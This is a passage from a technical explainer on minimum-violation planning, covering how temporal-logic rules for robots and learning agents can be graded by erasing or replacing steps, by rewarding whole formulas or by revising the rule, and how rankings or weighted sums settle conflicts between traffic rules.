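# Minimum-violation planning and graded violation of temporal-logic rules

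## Why does an all-or-nothing rule leave an agent without guidance once it is broken?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing the order of events in time. Pnueli proposed it in 1977 as a way to specify what a computer program should do, and engineers now also use it to write rules for robots and learning agents, such as never hit anything, stay in the right lane, or eventually reach the drop-off point. A complete run of behaviour either keeps such a rule or breaks it. Minimum-violation planning is the search for behaviour that completes a task while breaking the rules as little as possible. This requires replacing the two-way verdict with a degree of violation, for example by adding a penalty for each bad step or measuring how far past a limit the agent went.

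One reason for interest in grading violations is that an agent that has broken an all-or-nothing rule cannot undo the violation, and from then on the rule gives it no reason to prefer one course of action to another. For the usual kinds of agent, this follows from some short algebra.

### Runs, propositions and temporal operators

For example, a delivery robot might work in a building with some flooded corridors. Its designers give it one rule, never be in water, and one task, to carry a parcel to a goal. On one trip it passes through six situations: dry floor, water 4 cm deep, water 1 cm deep, dry floor, water 2 cm deep, and the goal, which is dry. After the first wet step, it could have taken a completely dry detour. The detour would have reduced its task reward by *g*, for example because the parcel would have arrived late.

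Temporal logic describes such a trip with atomic propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at each step. This example needs only two, *wet* and *goal*. A run, or trace, is the sequence of situations the agent passes through, each described by the propositions true in it. The robot's run is: nothing, *wet*, *wet*, nothing, *wet*, *goal*. The run leaves out the depths, since 4 cm and 1 cm both count as *wet*.

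Linear temporal logic (LTL), the standard language, adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". "Next *p*" is true at a step if *p* is true at the following step. "Always *p*" is true if *p* holds now and at every later step, and "eventually *p*" is true if *p* holds now or at some later step. "*p* until *q*" is true if *q* holds now or later and *p* holds at every step before that. The robot's rule is "always not *wet*". The designer could instead have written "not *wet* until *goal*", which requires the robot to deliver the parcel but allows *wet* afterwards. Operators can also be nested. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a robot that must go to a certain region whenever it receives a parking signal, which can be written as "always, if *park*, then eventually *there*".

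LTL was originally defined for infinite runs. Deliveries end, as do most episodes in which an agent learns, so much of the work on learning agents uses LTLf, the version for finite runs. The usual reference is De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The grammar is nearly the same, but "next *p*" is false at the last step because there is no next step. LTLf therefore has a second operator, "weak next", which is true there by default. LTLf also requires "eventually *goal*" to be satisfied by the end of the run. On an infinite run, nobody can ever observe the robot breaking that rule, since it might still reach the goal later. In both versions, however, the robot breaks "always not *wet*" at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

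### The rule automaton and its sink

A program that checks a rule while the robot is moving can keep track of what remains to be done instead of storing the whole run. In *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) work with progression, a technique that rewrites the formula after each step into the part that later steps still have to meet. For example, if the formula is "always not *wet* and eventually *goal*", a dry step short of the goal leaves it unchanged. A dry step at the goal leaves only "always not *wet*". A wet step leaves "false", a condition that no continuation can meet.

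If each distinct remainder is a state and each way of getting from one to another is an arrow, the result is a rule automaton, a finite-state machine that reads a run step by step and records whether the rule is kept. Some states are accepting, meaning that a run that stopped there would satisfy the formula. Every LTLf formula has a deterministic automaton, in which each run leads to exactly one state. The automaton can be enormous for long formulas (the worst case is doubly exponential, as Winkler and colleagues point out), but the robot's rule needs only two states. Infinite runs need a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if it visits certain states infinitely often.

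*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) divides non-accepting states into temporary violation, which the agent can still repair, and permanent violation, which it can't. A robot on dry floor that has yet to reach its goal is in temporary violation of "eventually *goal*", which it can repair by getting there. A violation is permanent when the automaton is in a state from which no accepting state is reachable. For present purposes, all such states can be merged into a single rejecting sink. The automaton enters the sink when the agent breaks the rule beyond repair, and stays there whatever the agent does next. *Accelerated Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications with Counting Semantics* (2014) calls a state whose only transition is to itself a "trap state", and its monitors can also have one for permanent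 satisfaction.

Here is the robot's run, read by the automaton for "always not *wet*":

| Step | Situation | True propositions | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry floor | none | kept so far |
| 2 | water, 4 cm | *wet* | sink |
| 3 | water, 1 cm | *wet* | sink |
| 4 | dry floor | none | sink |
| 5 | water, 2 cm | *wet* | sink |
| 6 | goal | *goal* | sink |

Had the robot taken the dry detour after step 2, the last column would look exactly the same.

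### An agent that can see the automaton

The standard model of an agent that makes choices under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. To connect it with temporal logic one adds a labelling function $L$, which lists the propositions true in each state. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state, and its value from state $s$ is the expected sum of the rewards that follow:

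$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad s_0 = s.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ten points received three steps later are worth 7.29 points now. An optimal policy is one with the highest value from every state.

In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the probabilities and has to find a good policy by trial and error. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow if the agent takes $a$ in $s$ and acts well afterwards. Each time the agent takes $a$ in $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in $s'$, Q-learning moves the estimate part of the way towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The estimate therefore counts only reward received from $s$ onwards, and in the basic version, with one table entry per pair, it changes only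 when the agent takes $a$ in $s$.

Rules fit awkwardly into an MDP because they depend on history. A robot on a dry tile cannot tell from the tile whether it has been in water. The usual remedy is a product MDP whose states are pairs $(s,q)$, with $s$ a state of the original MDP and $q$ a state of the rule automaton. In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020) define it so that $s$ moves to $s'$ with the original probability while $q$ changes as the automaton reads the labels $L(s')$. The agent can track $q$ by reading labels, without knowing any of the probabilities. If a neural network replaces the table, the designer can give it the automaton's state as an extra input, as Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler do for Pac-Man agents in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*.

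The automaton also has to cover runs that break the rule. If it contains only the permitted transitions, it has no transition to take at the first wet step. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that learning therefore requires a "total" automaton, which tracks violating runs as well as satisfying ones. Designers can then attach rewards or penalties to its states. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) used this to let an outside authority impose LTLf rules on a learner that has its own task and perceives the world through different features.

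### What a penalty does after the first wet step

Suppose the robot is at step 2, in 4 cm of water, with its automaton in the sink state. If it goes straight on, it will cross 1 cm of water, dry floor and 2 cm of water, then reach the goal, collecting task reward $R$ from this step onwards. If it takes the detour, it will stay dry and collect $R - g$. Assume for now that every episode lasts a fixed number of steps, so a robot that arrives early waits at the goal.

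One natural design applies a single penalty $P$ when the robot enters the sink. Both continuations come after that penalty, so both totals include the same $-P$, and going straight on scores $g$ higher than the detour whether $P$ is 10 or a million. The robot's value estimate at this point does not include $P$ at all, because the estimate covers only future rewards and the penalty has already been applied.

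A penalty $p$ at every step spent in the sink seems more promising, since it goes on hurting. But the robot is in the sink for good. It pays on the dry floor of the detour just as it pays in the water, and with $n$ steps left either route costs it

$$C = p\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}) = p\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

(or $np$ if there is no discounting). Making the episode infinite doesn't help either, because with $\gamma$ below 1, $C$ becomes $p/(1-\gamma)$, which is again the same for every continuation.

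The same result holds with more than two routes and when the robot does not know where its actions will lead. Once $q$ is the sink it never changes, so this part of the product is a copy of the original MDP with a constant $C$ subtracted from the value of every policy. A policy's value is therefore $V^\pi(s) - C$, where $V^\pi(s)$ is its value without the rule. Subtracting the same constant from every policy does not change which is best. After its first wet step, the robot's best policy is the one it would have had without the rule, and it will skip the detour whenever $g$ is positive, however small.

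The penalty matters before the first wet step, when some options lead to the sink and others don't. A large enough $P$ will keep the robot dry if it is able to stay dry. But if the first wet step was a skid, or if there was no dry way out of the room, making $P$ larger does not change what the robot does afterward.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, describe a case with the same structure. In their game a merchant carries goods across a map to a market, and one norm forbids it to enter areas where bandits attack. The map forces the merchant through one dangerous area and later gives it a choice about a second. If the automaton had stayed in its sink, they remark, the merchant would have disobeyed at the second area too, because it would be "punished either way after the first violation". (They return the automaton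 to an earlier state after each violation, a reset, and the merchant they trained goes round.)

Some learners have even less guidance than the robot. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard approach in this field, which looks for a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Often the formula includes the task. Hasanbeig and colleagues note that once the automaton is in a rejecting sink, this probability is zero under any policy. Their reward is then zero too, because it is positive only when the automaton reaches certain accepting states. A robot trained in this way on "always not *wet* and eventually *goal*" therefore gets no reward after step 2, whether it delivers the parcel or sits in the puddle.

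### Episodes that end early

Fixed-length episodes are a simplification. A delivery normally ends when the robot arrives, so the length of the episode depends on what the robot does. A one-off penalty on entry still doesn't distinguish between continuations. A per-step penalty now does, but only by their length. Suppose going straight on takes four more steps and the detour takes six. Without discounting, the penalty totals $4p$ on the wet route and $6p$ on the dry one, and the detour loses by $g + 2p$. The designer meant the penalty to keep the robot out of water, but here it gives the robot another reason to wade. A detour shorter than the wet route would win for a large enough $p$, but only because it was shorter. And if the robot can end the episode some other way, such as by driving down a stairwell, a large enough $p$ will make that its best option.

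Applying the penalty at the end of the episode reverses this incentive. Discounting shrinks a late penalty, so the robot gains by delaying the end. Neufeld and colleagues saw related stalling in agents that earned a reward for every step on which they complied with a norm. The agents prolonged their episodes to collect more reward and got stuck in cycles.

A designer might instead end each training episode at the first wet step. This gives the robot an incentive to stay dry, since getting wet forfeits the remaining task reward, but it also means that the robot never acts during training from a state in which the rule is already broken. In a table of Q-values, the entries for $(s, \text{sink})$ keep their initial values, and a neural network has to extrapolate from states in which the rule is unbroken. If the designer left $q$ out of the robot's state, the robot will at least recognise the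 dry tiles it reaches later, and will act on them as if it had never broken the rule. Under a constant penalty, the robot may have learned where each route leads but have no incentive to avoid further water, whereas here it has no experience of what follows a violation. When it skids into a puddle on a real delivery, nobody restarts the episode, so it has to keep choosing actions without that experience.

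### Two reasons to grade

Human rules often cover what to do when a rule is broken. A contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect when an agent violates another obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to make sure the medicine cabinet is full and, if it isn't, ought to make sure an order goes out next.

The robot's designers presumably wanted something similar: stay out of the water, and if you do end up in it, get out and stay out. "Always not *wet*" expresses only the first half. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) suggests that, for cases like this, penalties might vary with how much of a set of norms the agent violates, but leaves open whether an agent could learn to handle such cases from penalties alone. This is the main question about graded violation, whether it gives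 useful guidance to an agent that has already broken a rule. A separate penalty for each wet step would at least distinguish the robot's two routes, since one has two wet steps still to come and the other has none.

Much of the planning literature adopted grading for another reason, which is that sometimes no run keeps all the rules. Ordinary synthesis methods, as *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) describes them, find a strategy that satisfies the specification if there is one and otherwise report failure. A failure report is of little use for controlling a car in traffic. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, consider a car that must always travel in the right lane but finds it blocked. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues found that one of Singapore's official driving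 handbooks advises a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, while another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. A driver who wants to pass a badly parked car on a narrow road with such a line has to break one rule or the other. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that keeping every rule can also be impossible when other road users break the rules, the specifications are too restrictive, or the planner's assumptions are wrong.

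An all-or-nothing verdict rates every available option the same in both kinds of case, and the same tools are used for both, but the two need different things from a measure of violation. The car behind the parked vehicle has not yet broken a rule, and a fairly crude measure may be enough for it. If keeping the gap matters less than not crossing the line, the car can squeeze past. The robot in 4 cm of water has only one rule, and every run still open to it breaks that rule. A measure that registers only which rules a run breaks will give all of those runs the same score, however carefully the rules are ranked. To help the robot, a measure has to depend on what happens after the first step into the water.

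## How can a cost be put on each step that breaks a rule?

For the rule "always not *wet*", the obvious measure is the number of wet steps. With other rules it is less clear what to count. Suppose a robot may visit region D only after region E, and it goes to D three times without ever visiting E. That could count as three mistakes (the visits to D) or one (leaving out E). Temporal logic does not determine which count is right, because a formula does not specify which steps are bad.

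Much of the planning literature defines the cost of a violation as the lowest total cost of edits that would make the run keep the rule. The usual edits are erasing a step or replacing it with a different one, and each edit has its own cost.

### Erasing steps

The erasing method comes from *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (2013), a paper about cars that can reach their destination only by breaking a traffic rule for a while. Its lead author, Tůmová (2013), in *Quantitative Formal Methods for High-level Robot Path Planning*, gives the definitions and proofs in full. The level of unsafety of a run $w$ under a rule $\psi$ is

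$$\lambda(w,\psi) = \min_{I \,:\, w \setminus I \text{ keeps } \psi} |I| \cdot \varpi(\psi).$$

Here $I$ is a set of steps, $w \setminus I$ is the run with those steps erased, and $\varpi(\psi)$ is the rule's priority, a whole number. By convention the empty run keeps every rule, so erasing every step always leaves a run that keeps the rule. The level is zero exactly when the run already keeps the rule.

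The delivery robot's run was nothing, *wet*, *wet*, nothing, *wet*, *goal*. Erasing steps 2, 3 and 5 leaves nothing, nothing, *goal*, which satisfies "always not *wet*". Erasing fewer steps would not satisfy the rule, so with a priority of 1, the level of unsafety is 3. The definition also settles the question about regions D and E. The three early visits to D count as three, because erasing can remove them but cannot insert a visit to E.

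Many rules allow more than one way to repair a run, so the definition takes a minimum. One of Tůmová's traffic rules forbids weaving, which says that a car that comes back from the sidewalk to the road must stay on the road for at least four steps. A car that goes back to the sidewalk after one, two or three steps breaks this rule. The repair erases those steps on the road, so with a priority of 3 the level of unsafety is 3, 6 or 9. (If either stretch on the sidewalk were shorter than the stretch on the road between them, erasing it instead would give a lower level.) She chose the numbers so that ten steps on the sidewalk, at 1 each, would count as worse than one such manoeuvre.

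Counting steps has the drawback that the cost depends on how finely the model divides up the trip. If the designer halves the time step, the robot's three wet steps become six. Reyes Castro and colleagues therefore multiply each erased step by its duration $d_i$ as well as by the priority:

$$\lambda(w,\psi) = \min_{I \,:\, w \setminus I \text{ keeps } \psi} \; \sum_{i \in I} d_i \, \varpi(\psi).$$

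If the robot's three wet steps last 5, 2 and 1 seconds, its level of unsafety is 8.

Tůmová has a similar version that weights each erased step by the length of the move into it. She remarks that this suits "do not stay in the left lane" better than "never enter the left lane", which intuitively should cost the same however long the moves are, and she lets the designer choose between the two versions for each rule. But even the unweighted version adds a cost for every step in the left lane, so a long stay costs more than a short one under either choice. To penalize only entry, a rule has to apply to the moment of entry. Reyes Castro and colleagues make this possible by letting their automata read pairs of consecutive situations. A rule can then forbid the move from one lane to the other, and each crossing adds the same cost, however long it takes. A similar rule against moving from dry floor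 into water would penalize the delivery robot twice.

### How the automaton does the counting

A run of $n$ steps has $2^n$ sets of steps that one might erase, too many to try one by one. Tůmová avoids this search by adding transitions to the rule automaton. For every state and every possible set of true propositions, she adds a transition from that state back to itself, unless the automaton already has one. The original transitions cost zero and the added ones cost $\varpi(\psi)$. Taking an added transition amounts to erasing the step, since the automaton stays in the same state.

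The automaton now has a choice at each wet step. It can take the original transition into the sink, which costs nothing, or it can skip the step, pay 1 and stay in the state "kept so far". The cost of the run is the cost of the cheapest path through the automaton that ends in an accepting state:

| Step | True propositions | Original transition leads to | Cheapest accepting path | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
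| 1 | none | kept so far | original transition | 0 |
| 2 | *wet* | sink | skip | 1 |
| 3 | *wet* | sink | skip | 2 |
| 4 | none | kept so far | original transition | 2 |
| 5 | *wet* | sink | skip | 3 |
| 6 | *goal* | kept so far | original transition | 3 |

Entering the sink at step 2 would save 1, but no path leads out, because a skip taken in the sink returns to the sink. The sink is not an accepting state, so a path that enters it is never accepted. The designer can delete it, and the automaton Tůmová draws for "never be on the sidewalk" has a single state.

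Her proof that this total always equals the level of unsafety has two directions. If erasing $k$ steps repairs the run, the automaton accepts the shortened run at zero cost, and putting the $k$ steps back as skips gives an accepting path that costs $k$ times the priority. Conversely, if some accepting path contains $l$ skips, erasing those $l$ steps leaves a run that the original automaton accepts, so the level is at most $l$ times the priority.

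This changes the robot's situation after its first wet step. With the original automaton, every continuation began in the sink and carried the same penalty. Now the automaton stays in "kept so far" and penalises the next wet step just as it did the first. The penalty of 1 already incurred is the same for all continuations, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Going straight on adds 2, and the dry detour adds nothing. Tůmová's planner minimises the level of unsafety first and uses route length only to break ties, so it would take the detour however long it was. If the designer instead subtracts the level from the task reward, the robot will take the detour whenever the reward it gives up, $g$, is less than 2.

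### A skip that changes state

Reyes Castro and colleagues describe their automaton as a slight modification of the one in *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*. They add a penalized transition from every state to every other state, whereas Tůmová adds only transitions from a state to itself. A skipped step can therefore move their automaton to a different state.

The rule "D only after E" shows the difference. Its automaton has two accepting states, "E not yet visited" and "E visited", plus the sink. Suppose the rule has priority 1 and a run visits D three times without ever visiting E. If a skip has to stay in the same state, each visit adds 1 and the total cost is 3. If a skip can go to any state, the automaton can move to "E visited" on the first visit to D, which adds 1, and the other two visits add nothing. The total cost is then 1, although the level of unsafety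 is 3 by the paper's own definition.

The effect is just as large for "always not *wet*". The definition requires an automaton with a transition for every input, which for this rule means one with a sink. The automaton can enter the sink at step 2 and stay there until step 6 at no cost, then move to an accepting state at a cost of 1, so the robot's run costs 1. Any run that breaks any rule costs exactly one skip under this definition, because the automaton can follow its zero-cost transitions until the last step and skip only there. With durations, the run costs at most one skip for the length of the last step. Taken literally, the definition therefore brings back the all-or-nothing verdict.

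This looks like a mistake in the write-up. The paper states that the minimum path cost equals the level of unsafety and cites the earlier paper for the proof, and the proof in Tůmová's thesis needs skips that stay in the same state. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Modeling and Testing Multi-Agent Traffic Rules within Interactive Behavior Planning*, also describe the method as adding a transition "to the same state". The discrepancy doesn't affect the experiments by Reyes Castro and colleagues, because every automaton they use there has one state and no sink, so a skip must stay in the same state. But anyone who implements the printed definition for a rule with memory will get the wrong costs.

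### When the cheapest erasure is not the offence

Even the correct construction can leave an agent without guidance. Suppose the building has a flood alarm, and the rule is that the robot must never be in water after the alarm has sounded. The alarm sounds and the robot then spends three steps in water, so its run is *alarm*, *wet*, *wet*, *wet*. Erasing the wet steps would cost 3. Erasing the alarm costs only 1, and the remaining run keeps the rule because water is allowed when there has been no alarm. The level of unsafety is therefore 1.

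The cost was already 1 after the first wet step, so the second and third added nothing. A robot that has broken this rule once can keep wading indefinitely at no further cost, which is the same problem as in the sink. This happens because the method measures the lowest-cost repair of the whole run, which may not involve the steps that a person would call violations. Here the designer can avoid the problem by keeping *alarm* true for as long as the alarm is ringing. Each wet step is then also an alarm step, and the total cost of the three is 3 again.

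Esterle and colleagues have a different objection, that same-state skips do not let a designer distinguish violations that should be penalized once from violations whose penalty should grow over time. Their traffic planner adds a penalty when the automaton is about to enter the sink, then resets the automaton to its initial state. They wanted a car that overtakes on the right several times to be penalized each time. This method also gives 3 on the delivery robot's run, but it gives 1 with the one-off alarm, because the initial state has no record that the alarm sounded. The penalty also depends on the size of the time step, an issue they leave for future work.

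### Replacing steps

Erasing steps can only remove events that happened, so it suits prohibitions. Tůmová's planner treats reaching the goal as a separate requirement that every run must meet. *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost* (Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues, 2015) also assigns a cost to unfinished tasks. It replaces one step with another, which can add an event that never occurred.

Their example is a robot with the instruction "do not go on the carpets until the slippers are reached", or "not *carpet* until *slippers*". Carpets lie between the robot and the slippers, so it cannot comply. The user gives each proposition a cost according to its importance, here 1 for *carpet* and 10 for *slippers*. Replacing a step in which the propositions $\sigma$ are true with one in which $\tau$ are true then costs $\eta(\sigma,\tau)$, which depends on the propositions that are true in one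 and false in the other, written $\sigma \mathbin{\triangle} \tau$. The method has a max version and a sum version:

$$\eta_{\max}(\sigma,\tau) = \max_{p \,\in\, \sigma \triangle \tau} c(p), \qquad \eta_{\text{sum}}(\sigma,\tau) = \sum_{p \,\in\, \sigma \triangle \tau} c(p).$$

If $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are the same, the cost is zero. The max and sum versions differ only when a replacement changes several propositions at once. Suppose the robot must also keep off wet floor until it reaches the slippers, breaking this rule costs 2, and the robot steps on a soaked carpet. Replacing that step with bare dry floor costs 2 in the max version and 3 in the sum version. Lahijanian and colleagues recommend max for tasks that depend on one another, where failing at several is no worse than failing at the most important one, and sum for independent tasks.

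The distance to satisfaction of a run $w$ is the least total cost of turning it into a run of the same length that satisfies the formula $\varphi$:

$$d(w,\varphi) = \min_{\substack{w' \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ |w'| = |w|}} \; \sum_i \eta(w_i, w'_i).$$

A robot that crosses one carpet and reaches the slippers produces the run (nothing, *carpet*, nothing, *slippers*). Replacing *carpet* with nothing gives a satisfying run, so the distance is 1. A robot that stays where it is produces the run (nothing). The lowest-cost repair replaces nothing with *slippers*, so the distance is 10. The robot should therefore cross the carpet, as the user wanted.

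The automaton for this, which the paper describes as weighted skipping, labels each transition with both the robot's actual situation and the one the automaton reads. It changes state according to what it reads, and the transition's cost is $\eta$ applied to the two situations. When the robot is on the carpet, the automaton can read *carpet* at cost 0 and enter the sink, or read "nothing" at cost 1 and keep waiting for the slippers. As with erasing, only paths that end in an accepting state count.

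The method covers co-safe formulas, which a finite stretch of behaviour can satisfy whatever happens afterwards. "Always not *wet*" is not co-safe, because the delivery robot could still reach water later. The nearest co-safe equivalent is "not *wet* until *goal*", with, for example, a cost of 1 for *wet* and 10 for *goal*.

One would expect the robot's three wet steps to cost 3 again, but the distance is 2. The paper records a new entry in the run only when the true propositions change, so the robot's two consecutive wet steps become one, and the run reads nothing, *wet*, nothing, *wet*, *goal*. This is a reasonable way to describe a robot that moves continuously and visits regions, with no natural time step. It also means that ten minutes on a carpet cost no more than a second. (The planner itself does not quite match this. It divides the map into cells, and the graph it searches charges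 for each cell with the label *carpet* that the robot enters. The two agree only if every carpet is a single cell.)

Distance to satisfaction also has a maximum. However many carpets the robot crosses, replacing its first step with *slippers* repairs the run at a cost of 10, since anything is allowed after the slippers. This limit is sensible before the robot sets out, because if the slippers are worth 10, it should not cross more than ten carpets to get them. The limit is less sensible once the robot has crossed ten separate carpets, because every continuation then has a distance of exactly 10, whether the robot crosses more carpets, turns back or picks up the slippers from the floor in front of it.

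*Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications* (Kamale, Karyofylli and Vasile, 2021) handles erasing and replacing in one framework, where the user lists the permitted edits and their costs. A designer could use such a list to rule out erasing an alarm. The edits can also apply to groups of steps. In one example, a robot should spend one time unit at P1 and then two at P2. If it cannot get to P2, it may instead spend two units at S1 and then one at S2, for a single penalty. Methods that edit one step at a time cannot express this, because the substitute's three steps only make sense together. *Optimal Control Synthesis with Relaxed Global Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) uses the same kind of edit list for teams of robots.

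Kamale and colleagues also describe an older measure, the number of further steps needed to complete the task. It is useful for a robot that has run out of time halfway through its errands. The measure is undefined for a robot that has been in water under the rule "always not *wet*", because no continuation of the run can satisfy that rule.

### Rewarding whole formulas

*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* does without edits. The user writes a list of formulas $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ and attaches a reward to each, and the planner looks for the run $w$ with the highest total

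$$\text{Rew}(w) = \sum_{i \,:\, w \text{ satisfies } \phi_i} \text{rew}(\phi_i).$$

A run either earns the reward for a formula or does not. If "always not *wet*" is worth 5, the delivery robot loses the 5 at step 2, and breaking the rule again does not lower its reward further.

The choice makes sense for the long-term missions on infinite runs that the paper considers. A typical formula is "always eventually visit A", which requires the robot to keep returning to A forever. A robot that stops returning breaks the formula, but not at any particular step, and no finite number of replacements would repair the run.

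The designer can still get some grading by splitting a rule into several formulas. In Tůmová's example of a rescue mission, each of three vehicles has its own formula, worth 1, which requires that the vehicle survive and return to base. If one vehicle is lost, saving each of the others is still worth 1, whereas under a single formula for all three it would be worth nothing. The delivery robot could likewise have one formula for each puddle, so that going straight on would break two formulas and the detour only one. With the "next" operator, the designer could even write one formula for each time step, which would recover the count of wet steps. But the search space can grow exponentially with the total length of the formulas, so counting this way can take a lot of computation.

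### Changing the rule instead of the run

Another option is to edit the rule instead of the run. Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2014), in *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata*, look for the closest specification that the robot can satisfy. They keep the states of the rule automaton but delete conditions from its transitions, and they measure the distance between the old and new specifications by the number of conditions deleted. In their example, a robot has to tour several areas and return to its starting region while avoiding one of the areas. If the robot is fast, it needs wide safety margins, which block the way back. The user sees an open route on the map and doesn't know why the planner failed, but a revised specification would show what the robot can do instead.

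Kim and colleagues prove that finding the closest specification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. However, their fast heuristic found the best answer in most of their tests. Lahijanian and colleagues note that their high-level planner, which edits runs, needs only polynomial time.

In the delivery robot's automaton, the transition that stays in "kept so far" has the single condition "not *wet*". Deleting that condition is a revision of distance 1, and the revised rule allows the robot to spend any amount of time in water. The owner may find this useful to know before the trip, but it doesn't help the robot once it is in a puddle.

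### What the robot does next

The robot is at step 2 again, in its first puddle. Besides going straight on or taking the detour at once, it could stay in the puddle for one more step and then take the detour. The methods give these three runs the following total costs, with every weight for *wet* set to 1:

| Method | Straight on | One more wet step, then the detour | Detour at once |
|---|---|---|---|
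| Erasing steps | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Replacing steps, with repeats merged | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole formulas (number broken) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Revising the rule (conditions deleted) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only erasing rewards the robot for getting out of the water immediately. Merging repeats discourages it from entering a second puddle but not from lingering in the first. It even discourages the robot from stepping onto small dry patches in the middle of a large puddle, because returning to the water counts as another entry. Whether this is a fault depends on the rule. For a car that has pulled out to pass two parked vehicles, staying out between them is better than weaving, and Tůmová had to add a separate rule to get that behaviour. Under the other two methods, the robot ignores the water and skips the detour for any positive $g$, as it did with the original automaton.

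None of the methods accounts for depth, because the run doesn't include it. The designer can add a proposition *deep*, true when the water is deeper than 3 cm, with a cost of 3 on top of the 1 for *wet*. If the robot must avoid both until it reaches the goal, the sum version of replacing gives a deep step a cost of 4 and a shallow one a cost of 1. But if the planner also merges repeats, moving from deep water into shallow water changes the set of true propositions and adds a cost of 1, while staying in deep water adds nothing. If the robot can get out on either side, the planner will then send it through the deep water.

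## Which rule should give way when not all can be kept?

A planner that measures how badly a run violates each rule gets a list of numbers, one per rule, and needs a way to decide which of two lists is better. This is easy if one run does at least as well as the other on every rule, but usually each run does better on some rules and worse on others.

Take the conflict from Singapore's driving handbooks again. A van is badly parked on a narrow road, and the car behind it cannot pass without either crossing the solid double white line or coming within a metre of the van. Add a third rule, that the car must not hold up the traffic behind. The van's driver is walking back and will be gone in nine seconds. The car can wait, squeeze past slowly inside its lane, or swing out over the line. Counting one for each second that breaks a rule gives these costs:

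| Run | Line | Gap | Hold-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 3 | 0 | 0 |

### Ranked classes with weights inside them

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues combine rules in a prioritized safety specification. The designer sorts the rules into classes $\Psi_1, \dots, \Psi_n$, from the most important to the least, and gives each rule $\psi$ a whole-number weight $\rho(\psi)$. The cost of a run $w$ in class $i$ is

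$$\lambda_i(w) = \sum_{\psi \in \Psi_i} \rho(\psi)\, \lambda(w,\psi),$$

where $\lambda(w,\psi)$ is the level of unsafety, with its own priority factor set to 1 because $\rho$ now does that job. The planner compares the lists $(\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n)$ in lexicographic order. At the first class where two runs differ, the run with the lower cost wins, and the classes below have no effect. Travel time can go at the end of the list to settle ties.

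Suppose the designer puts the line in the first class, and the gap and the hold-up together in the second with a weight of 1 each. The weighted violations are then (0, 9) for waiting, (0, 6) for squeezing past and (3, 0) for crossing the line, so the car squeezes past. If each rule has its own class, in the order line, gap, hold-up, the violations are those in the table and the car waits. It would wait even if the van's driver had gone for an hour, because under this order 3,600 seconds of hold-up matter less than one second inside the gap.

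### One weighted sum

Putting every rule in the same class gives a plain weighted sum, which several driving benchmarks use. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) lists CommonRoad, nuPlan and NAVSIM as examples.

With equal weights, the car crosses the line, because crossing has a total weighted violation of 3, against 6 for squeezing past and 9 for waiting. If the line rule has a weight of 4, the total for crossing rises to 12 and the car squeezes past. If the line rule has a weight of 5 and the gap rule a weight of 2, the totals are 15 for crossing, 12 for squeezing past and 9 for waiting, so the car waits. Fairly small changes to the weights can therefore select any of the three runs.

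With a weight of 4 on the line and 1 on the gap, one second across the line counts as much as four seconds inside the gap. No highway code gives such a figure, and it would have to change if the designer measured the gap in centimetres instead of seconds. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* adds that weights are easy to misinterpret and depend heavily on the scenario. In the van example, leaving aside the option of waiting, any weight above 2 on the line keeps the car in its lane, because three seconds across the line then counts for more than six inside the gap. If the van were a long lorry, so that squeezing past took 18 seconds and crossing took 4, the weight would have to be above 4.5 to keep the car in its lane. A car given a weight of 4 after tests with vans would therefore cross the line for such a lorry.

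A weighted sum also rules out some compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose three runs violate two rules by (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). With weights $a$ and $b$, their weighted sums are $10b$, $6a + 6b$ and $10a$. The smaller of $10a$ and $10b$ is at most their average, $5a + 5b$, so minimizing the sum never selects the middle run. A strict priority order between the rules also selects one of the extremes.

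### Rules that nobody has ranked

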